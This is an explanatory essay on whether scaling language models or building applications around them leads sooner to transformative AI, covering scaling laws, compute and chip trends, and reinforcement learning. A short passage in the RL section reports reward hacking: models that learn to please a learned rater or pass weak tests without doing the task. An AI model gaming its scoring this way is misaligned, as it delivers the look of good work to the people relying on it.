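# Scaling language models or engineering applications: which route leads to transformative AI

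## What the two claims say and the terms they use

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about how it will arrive. Some think laboratories will get there by training ever-larger language models with ever more computing power, until a model becomes generally intelligent and begins to improve itself. Others think engineers will transform the economy sooner by building applications around existing models, and that this doesn't require general intelligence.

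### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, gives more influence to the earlier tokens that matter most for predicting the next one.

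Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, so a run of 10^26 FLOP involves 100 trillion trillion operations.

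The usual measure of success is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity: the average error of the model's predictions on text held back from training. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the error on that token is −log(0.5), about 0.69. If it gave the correct token one chance in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is

$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$

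where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from model size, data and compute.

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They may show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to a score. At first the score mostly reflected which answers people liked, but increasingly it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news publication Transformer, credits RL with automatic checks for much of the recent progress in reasoning,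 coding and computer use.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but running it still takes computing power, called run-time compute. Developers can use more of it for longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many copies working at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates longer reasoning with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that responded at once answered "sugar cube", while one that first wrote out its reasoning checked pencils, coffee beans and candles against each line and settled on the coffee bean.

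Models improve through more compute and through algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods or data that lets the same compute produce a better model. The transformer was an algorithmic advance, which makes it hard to treat scale and ideas as opposites.

### Agents and harnesses

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry the request out. That software is called the harness, and it includes everything around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it takes actions, sees the results and continues. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and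 "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but many use the words interchangeably.

In an agent that fixes bugs, the harness first sends the model a description of the bug and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the text, and calls the model again. When the model proposes a change, the harness applies it, runs the tests, and includes any failure messages in the next call. This continues until the tests pass or the harness reaches its step limit.

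*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic (the laboratory that makes the Claude models), includes arithmetic that illustrates how much a model's surroundings matter. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds on three attempts in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, which is dismal for a service that has to treat every customer correctly. But if a test can pick out a correct attempt, the same model needs only one success in three attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

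This also makes progress hard to attribute. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a higher score may come from either. The same caution applies to broad measures of progress such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

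Application engineering makes a given model useful for a task without pretraining a larger one. It includes harnesses, task data, integration with a company's existing software, and redesigned workflows. The boundary between application engineering and laboratory training is blurred. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own insurance claims is doing application engineering, but its work is technically quite similar to a laboratory's use of RL on office tasks.

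### The claim for scaling

The strongest form of the scaling claim is that using more compute to train larger language models on more data will eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The argument is that larger models predict text better, and predicting text well requires much of the knowledge and reasoning that went into writing it. Since AI research is cognitive work, AGI would then start a self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The resulting systems would transform the economy.

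Supporters of the scaling route can accept that companies adopt new tools slowly. The first user of an automated AI researcher would be the laboratory that built it, which would already want to use it. A system that can do any cognitive job can also do the work that slows adoption, such as connecting software and reorganising a department.

The usual historical support comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers had spent years encoding human understanding of the game when a program based on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems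 built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

The essay supports less of the chain than its admirers sometimes suggest. It does not discuss language models. The two methods Sutton singles out, search and learning, correspond to run-time compute and reinforcement learning at least as well as to pretraining on more text. Sutton also wants systems that make discoveries rather than hold the ones people have already made, and a model trained on human writing holds many of those. Sutton grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, so someone who thinks that applications will transform the economy *sooner* can accept every example in the essay.

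### The claim for applications

The application claim starts from models that companies can already rent or download. Engineers pick a task and build a system that gives the model the right information, divides the work into steps and checks the results. Companies then reorganize jobs around the system. Repeating this across thousands of tasks changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, even though no single system can do everything and none redesigns itself.

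An early and ambitious version came from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written just before language models came to dominate the field. Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as one general agent with its own goals, and described AI systems instead as products of research and development that perform tasks, or provide services. Drexler expected the range of services to widen until it covered practically everything, including developing new services. On this account, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, and no single service needs to have it.

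Drexler's route also includes recursive improvement. He argues that advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This improvement would then happen across a whole industry of tools and developers, without needing an agent that rewrites itself. His route therefore shares its later stages with the scaling claim, and the two differ over what sort of system gets there.

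The case for language models, which took shape in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4, was that existing models would have large effects as people worked out how to apply them, even without further breakthroughs. Expert advice, management and perhaps software development seemed likely to be affected first. The biggest effects would come where demand rises steeply as the price falls, because otherwise automation displaces some workers without greatly increasing the amount of work done. Automating research, or the ability to form and carry out plans, would matter more and be harder. The case also included an objection to simple scaling. A model trained to imitate human writing gets its ability from that writing, so its progress should slow somewhere near human level unless developers add another source of improvement. RL on tasks with checkable answers is one such source, so the objection applies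 only to models that learn by imitation alone.

The language models that made applications easy to build also contradicted part of Drexler's view. In the 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler recalls expecting specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. Drexler still thought the services framework fitted well, since developers still adapt the general model to particular jobs with prompts and extra training, but conceded that general agents may be easier to achieve than he supposed in the 2019 report.

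Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that crossing some threshold of capability has no immediate economic effect, because people must still develop products, train workers, change organisations and settle the rules. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computing, and they are unsure whether a long-term transformation will follow at all. Their essay therefore supports the view that applications decide the outcome, but not the view that applications will deliver it soon.

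The definition of AGI can also settle the dispute unintentionally. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world and cannot be tested in a laboratory, since whether a system outperforms medical researchers depends partly on what experiments people allow it to run. Under that definition, a collection of applications that took over most paid work might itself count as AGI, and transformation "without general intelligence" would be nearly impossible. Defining AGI as AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work leaves the question open.

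### Four readings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling alone is enough often mean different things by "alone".

| Reading | What may grow or improve | What counts as something extra |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Model size, training text and pretraining compute | RL, run-time compute, new methods, application engineering |
| All compute | The above, plus compute for RL and at run time | New methods, application engineering |
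| Compute and algorithms | The above, plus better methods and data | Application engineering |
| Everything a laboratory does | The above, plus the laboratory's own harnesses and products | Work by other companies |

Laboratories have already stopped relying on pretraining only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training and from compute at the time of use, where earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a change of pace to April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a stronger focus on RL. Somebody who counts only pretraining as scaling will look elsewhere for the cause, while somebody who counts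 all compute can claim it as a success for scaling. (The timing does not prove either of them right, since methods were improving over the same period.)

The definition of "scaling" also changes who counts as a sceptic. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research with big computers. He is rejecting scaling if the word covers only compute, but describing how it continues if the word also covers algorithms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is similarly hard to place. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

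The broadest reading of "scaling" is the easiest to defend, but it concedes most of what is in dispute. Anthropic built Claude Code and OpenAI built Codex, and both products are harnesses. If this work counts as scaling, then so does much application engineering, and the rival claim covers only the work of other companies.

### Three separate questions

Scaling is sufficient if scaling alone would produce transformative AI, on some stated reading of "alone". It could be sufficient in principle and still not be the faster route, because engineers might transform the economy with weaker models first. Scaling could also fall short of AGI and still supply the models that made the applications work. Judging which route is faster therefore requires separate evidence about how quickly models improve and how quickly companies put them to use.

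Each route helps the other in some respects. Scaling gives applications better models, and also cheaper ones, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Application engineering can also improve models. Hugging Face explains that in RL for agents, the harness runs many attempts at a task in parallel, and the scored attempts become the data used to update the model's weights. A good harness for a coding product can therefore help train the next coding model.

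The strongest form of feedback would be AI systems that speed up AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

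## How larger training runs improve a language model, and what unlimited compute would buy

Pretraining only is the easiest of the four readings of "scaling alone" to test, because researchers can predict its results with a scaling law. To fit one, they train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss of each. They can then extend the curve to predict the loss of models that would be too expensive to train just to measure it.

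### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula to more than 400 models, the largest of which had over 16 billion parameters:

$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, which the model reads roughly once.

The first term, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some text is impossible to guess, such as the next surname in a list of wedding guests. The second term, the size penalty, is the loss that a perfectly trained model with N parameters would have above E. The third, the data penalty, is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so ten times as many parameters cut the size penalty to about 46% of its previous value,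 and ten times as much text cuts the data penalty to about 52%. Each further tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

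Since a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, a bigger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 work was a precursor to this formula, recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the budget, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher followed this approach, with 175 billion and 280 billion parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens each.

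Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights and which developers lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every run and taken losses from partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training two models with 10^21 FLOP each. The model near the size they recommended (2.80 billion parameters) outperformed the one near the size the older work recommended (4.74 billion).

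*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was also close to optimal on the Pile, a different collection of text. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer billions of queries may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

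### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, close to Gopher's budget. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Since 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, the size penalty is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. The same calculation for the text gives a data penalty of 0.163.

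| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla's text, unlimited size | infinite | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |
| Chinchilla's size, unlimited text | 70 billion | infinite | 0.083 | 0 | 1.77 |

Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part above E, is about 0.247. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only a third of it. Removing the rest would take more text, which is the clearest reason to doubt that compute alone can greatly improve pretraining.

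The figure of one third is uncertain. Other researchers later refitted the formula and disputed its constants, and even the original methods gave different results. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the best number of training tokens is 1.7 trillion by one method and 4.1 trillion by the fitted formula. Two of the three methods found that parameters and tokens should grow in almost exactly equal proportion, which in this formula requires equal exponents. With equal exponents, the size and data penalties are the same at the best split of a budget, so unlimited size would remove about half of the reducible loss. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than a range of a third to a half.

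Increasing parameters and training text together works better, but the compute required grows quickly. Based on the published constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, with roughly 8 times the parameters and 12 times the text.

### What a lower loss is worth

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. This is a geometric average, so a few badly wrong guesses lower it a lot. The figure would be about 16% for a model of unlimited size trained on the same text, and about 18% at the floor of 1.69. Measured this way, the remaining gain seems small.

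But these probabilities are a poor guide to what a model can do. The formula gives Gopher and Chinchilla losses only 0.06 apart, which correspond to probabilities of 13.6% and 14.4%. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions across many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are commas, common words and the ends of words already begun. A model that learned to get the decisive step of a proof right would improve its predictions for very few of them.

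The formula therefore does not predict which abilities appear at a given loss, such as whether a model at 1.75 or 1.69 could run a research project. Supporters of scaling can argue that the last few hundredths of loss contain the hardest and most valuable predictions, and sceptics can argue that they contain trivia, because the curve is consistent with both views.

The formula also treats all tokens alike, so a page of spam counts for as much as a page of a textbook. Its constants are specific to a particular way of training, and algorithmic progress can change them. The formula does not include RL or run-time compute, so a laboratory could improve its products a great deal while the pretraining loss stayed the same.

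### Unlimited compute with a fixed amount of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) looks for better ways to use unlimited compute than training an infinitely large model. The paper's motivation is that the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows about 3%, so laboratories will eventually have far more compute than text to use it on.

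They limited the training text to a tiny 200 million tokens and first tried the obvious approach of training larger models on it repeatedly. This soon stopped working. After too many repetitions, the model memorised the text and got worse on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was about 3.75.

The first improvement was to strengthen weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the weights towards zero during training to discourage memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this and the other settings tuned, the models could be trained on the text 8 to 16 times without getting worse, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. A curve fitted to four model sizes predicts a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

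The second improvement was ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random weights and sees the text in a different order, so each picks up somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Increasing both the size and number of models lowers the predicted limit to 3.17.

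To match that limit, the ordinary approach would need 5.17 times as much text. This figure relies partly on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, but Kim and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, which did as well as the ordinary approach would with 3.75 times as much text. Distilling an ensemble of eight models into a single model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

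The gains carried over to three simple benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by about 9% on average. They also appeared in a more practical setting, when Kim and colleagues continued pretraining an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of this text scored slightly higher than a single model trained on 73 billion, although the single model used standard settings and so was not the strongest possible baseline.

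If a fivefold saving held at Chinchilla's scale, unlimited compute would bring the loss in the worked example down to about 1.79 rather than 1.85, removing nearly 60% of the reducible loss. That is far from certain, because the main experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 900 times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on. The fitted curves predict that the saving persists with more text, but Kim and colleagues call them noisy, and each is fitted to four points.

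Even if the saving persists, it can be made only once. If compute grows fourfold each year, the rule of equal proportions requires the amount of text to double each year, so a fivefold saving would cover about two and a half years of growth.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

A laboratory with unlimited compute could use it for things other than predicting text. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what developers could have built if a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) In this scenario, memory and bandwidth improve to match, but the ideas are still those of 2020. Projects that actually used about 10^23 FLOP, such as GPT-3, would use about 10^35 instead. Kokotajlo then asked how likely it is that transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2020.

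Kokotajlo sketched five projects:

- **OmegaStar** enlarges DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar to the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games in an online store, then on predicting text, images and video, and on chatting with billions of people.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10^17 parameters. People write a library of prompts for it that break tasks into parts, check facts and combine the answers. An evolutionary search then tries out thousands of large "bureaucracies" made of such calls and keeps the best.
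- **Crystal Nights** evolves creatures in a virtual world designed to reward intelligence. Repeating natural evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP on one estimate, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient.
- **Skunkworks** runs engineering simulations in far greater detail and searches automatically through generations of designs.
- **Neuromorph** starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in the missing details at random and searches for variations that learn.

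Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that something transformative would follow, and said the figure would be 99% without an allowance for other people's disagreement and unknown problems. This mattered for Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, which starts from how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with current ideas. Cotra gave about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. Raising that to 80% and leaving the rest of the model unchanged moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

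Only one of the five projects is mainly a language model, and it relies so heavily on prompts, tools and divided tasks that it counts as a very large harness by the definitions used here. Someone who accepts the 90% therefore accepts that compute is enough when people can use it for anything, including application engineering. This doesn't commit them to the view that a language model becomes transformative by growing.

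The main objection is that the projects only list inputs. Saying that engineers could run simulations with a million times more compute restates the hypothesis unless someone also shows what they would invent. In the discussion below *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo accepted that the post mostly described how the systems would be trained and left readers to draw the conclusion, because he lacked space and was somewhat reluctant to publish designs for AGI. The scaling law also doesn't show what the systems could do. It predicts a loss of about 1.70, almost at the floor, for the language model in Amp(GPT-7) if all its data behaved like text, but nobody knows what a model at the floor can do.

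Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more concrete version of this objection to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's own figures, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would cost about $3, yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced anything with a worm's abilities this way. Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph was the weakest of the five but still more likely than not to work, and that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even if they were 100 times harder, the attempt would cost only $300. Shah's argument is stronger, because compute for the worm was already cheap and researchers still didn't know how to connect the neurons or what to search for.

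Kokotajlo also relates the claim about 10^35 FLOP to amounts that somebody might really use. He argues that a person who is confident that twelve extra orders of magnitude would be enough should give six a fair chance too, because it would be odd to be so sure that the threshold lies in the upper half of the range. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but the five projects were sized for the larger budget and provide no separate evidence that the smaller one would be enough. Kokotajlo later said that one way he could be wrong is that the scaling laws might level off, which applies directly to language models. He gave this perhaps a 20% chance of happening within the first six orders of magnitude.

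### Chips, text and money

Six orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is about 10^29 FLOP, which laboratories could plausibly reach. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate for the most notable AI models of all kinds, 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The largest run in Epoch AI's data was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The fairy's 10^35 is 200 million times larger, and even at fivefold growth a year, reaching it would take another twelve years.

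Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Its *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in November 2026. If the largest training run grew only as fast as chip sales, it would go from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to about 10^29 in 2031.

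An estimate based on chips and electricity gives a similar figure. Suppose a laboratory used 11 gigawatts of the chips expected around 2030 for a single three-month run, at 40% of their peak speed. With about 450,000 processors per gigawatt, each capable of 1.4 × 10^16 operations a second, the run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. All of OpenAI's data centres together had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expected to have more than 10 in 2027. These estimates of run size are upper limits rather than forecasts, because the same chips also have to serve customers, run experiments and do RL, and a laboratory may get a better model by using its compute for experiments and RL.

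A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would call for about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. If laboratories could find only 200 trillion distinct tokens, still over 140 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, they could repeat text, as Kim and colleagues did, or make the model larger. If they only made the model larger, the formula gives a loss of about 1.74, against 1.73 with the full 800 trillion tokens. The shortage would hardly affect the loss, mostly because so little reducible loss would be left by then. (This extends the formula to more than 300,000 times Chinchilla's compute budget, so the second decimal place is unreliable.) The more important question is whether reducing the loss from 1.94 to 1.74 would be enough for transformative AI, which the formula cannot predict.

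Money may limit training runs before the supply of text does. The largest data centre Epoch AI found in the same survey cost about $35 billion, and according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Laboratories have expanded their compute faster than the chip industry has expanded its output by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

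After that, training runs could grow no faster than the world's supply of compute. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that this spending would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold annually, even with chips getting cheaper. It says this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Without that growth, progress would continue, since a constant budget still buys more and better chips each year. But the fastest scaling requires AI to have large economic effects before it becomes transformative, and so far the revenue that pays for scaling has come largely from people using models for coding and other agent work.

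## Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

The coding and agent work that pays for new data centres relies on abilities that developers strengthen mostly after pretraining, through RL and more run-time compute. The pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from either. It has been possible to see how much this matters since November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their models, going back to the first ChatGPT and the first Claude.

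### How a score changes a model

RL with automatic checks starts from a pretrained model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The developers collect problems and write a program to grade the answers.

In a common version of the procedure, the model attempts the same problem several times, say eight. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. The checking program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and the training algorithm subtracts the average score of the group. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The algorithm then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. In symbols, it moves the weights in the direction

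$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log p(y_i)$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to writing that attempt, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The process then repeats with other problems, many thousands of times.

The score doesn't show which steps helped. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the algorithm reinforces the detour too. Over many problems this mostly averages out, and habits that occur more often in correct attempts than in incorrect ones become more common. RL taught models to write long chains of reasoning by reinforcing habits such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result and starting again after a mistake.

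The same arithmetic shows why RL needs a good pretrained model. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem one time in ten thousand, the chance is 0.6%. Better pretraining therefore lets the model learn from more problems during RL.

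In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities, and RL as one of several ways to draw them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, and OpenAI built its later reasoning models by strengthening that ability. The distinction has some merit, but it matters less in practice than it may seem. If RL raises an ability's success rate from one attempt in ten thousand to nine in ten, it turns something useless to customers into a product. RL can also build on itself, since habits learned on easier problems raise the success rate on harder ones.

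### Why checkable answers matter

An automatic check takes very few resources, so a model can make millions of attempts without anyone reading them. The best checks, such as a proof checker that either accepts or rejects a proof written in a formal language, are also hard to fool.

Nothing similar exists for a legal strategy or a novel. Developers can train a second model to predict human judges' ratings and use its predictions as the score, but after enough RL the first model tends to produce answers that the second rates highly whether or not they are good. Programming tests have a milder version of this problem. If the tests try only three inputs, a program that lists the three expected outputs will pass. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic released in December, says the company runs thousands of RL environments, which are tasks paired with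 a way of scoring them. With heavy training, a scoring mistake in even one environment can teach a model to pursue a higher score instead of doing the task well.

RL should therefore help most on work that resembles its training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* contains some evidence for this. Progress on one of its four measures, built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on this setup. If so, the gains from RL carry over less well than one might hope, because WeirdML is still programming with a checkable result. But this is a single benchmark, and Epoch AI offers the explanation only as a possibility.

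### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces. A problem that takes many steps, each depending on the last, may not fit into the calculation for one token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the calculations for later tokens. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning does ten thousand rounds of calculation before it answers.

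Extra tokens help only if the model uses them well, which it learns to do through RL. The effects of RL and run-time compute are hard to separate in past progress, both for this reason and because, as Epoch AI points out, laboratories expanded the two within the same few months. By Epoch AI's count, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length.

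Another way to use run-time compute is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same problem many times, starting from the beginning each time. If the attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in about 460.

When developers can't check which attempt is correct, they often take the most common answer, and more attempts can then make a correct result less likely. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost certainly pick the wrong one. More attempts also don't help with a problem that needs an idea the model never produces.

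Besides repeating attempts at a problem, parallel agents can divide it up, read one another's results and abandon approaches that have already failed. They suit work that splits easily, such as fixing a hundred unrelated bugs, better than work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project can only be done one step at a time, adding agents can make the whole project at most ten times faster.

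### Loss and capability compared

OpenAI measures its losses on text from its own codebase. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's losses. (Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) 机器之心 sets the losses beside AECI scores, which Anthropic has for both companies' models:

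| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
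| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Anthropic's much lower losses don't mean that its models predict text better. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Some text is easier to predict, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's software treats "unbelievable" as a single token and another's splits it into three, the second spreads the same difficulty over three predictions, and its average loss per token is a third as large.

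Companies can avoid this problem by using the same test. Microsoft got OpenAI's permission to use its test text and divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does, so Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for the model MAI-2 Base is directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The AECI scores are only roughly comparable across companies because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form.

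Within each company, the table shows large AECI gains that the loss doesn't account for. The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, yet AECI rose by more than 10 points from the first to the third. Between GPT-4o and o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this 22-point gain to RL.

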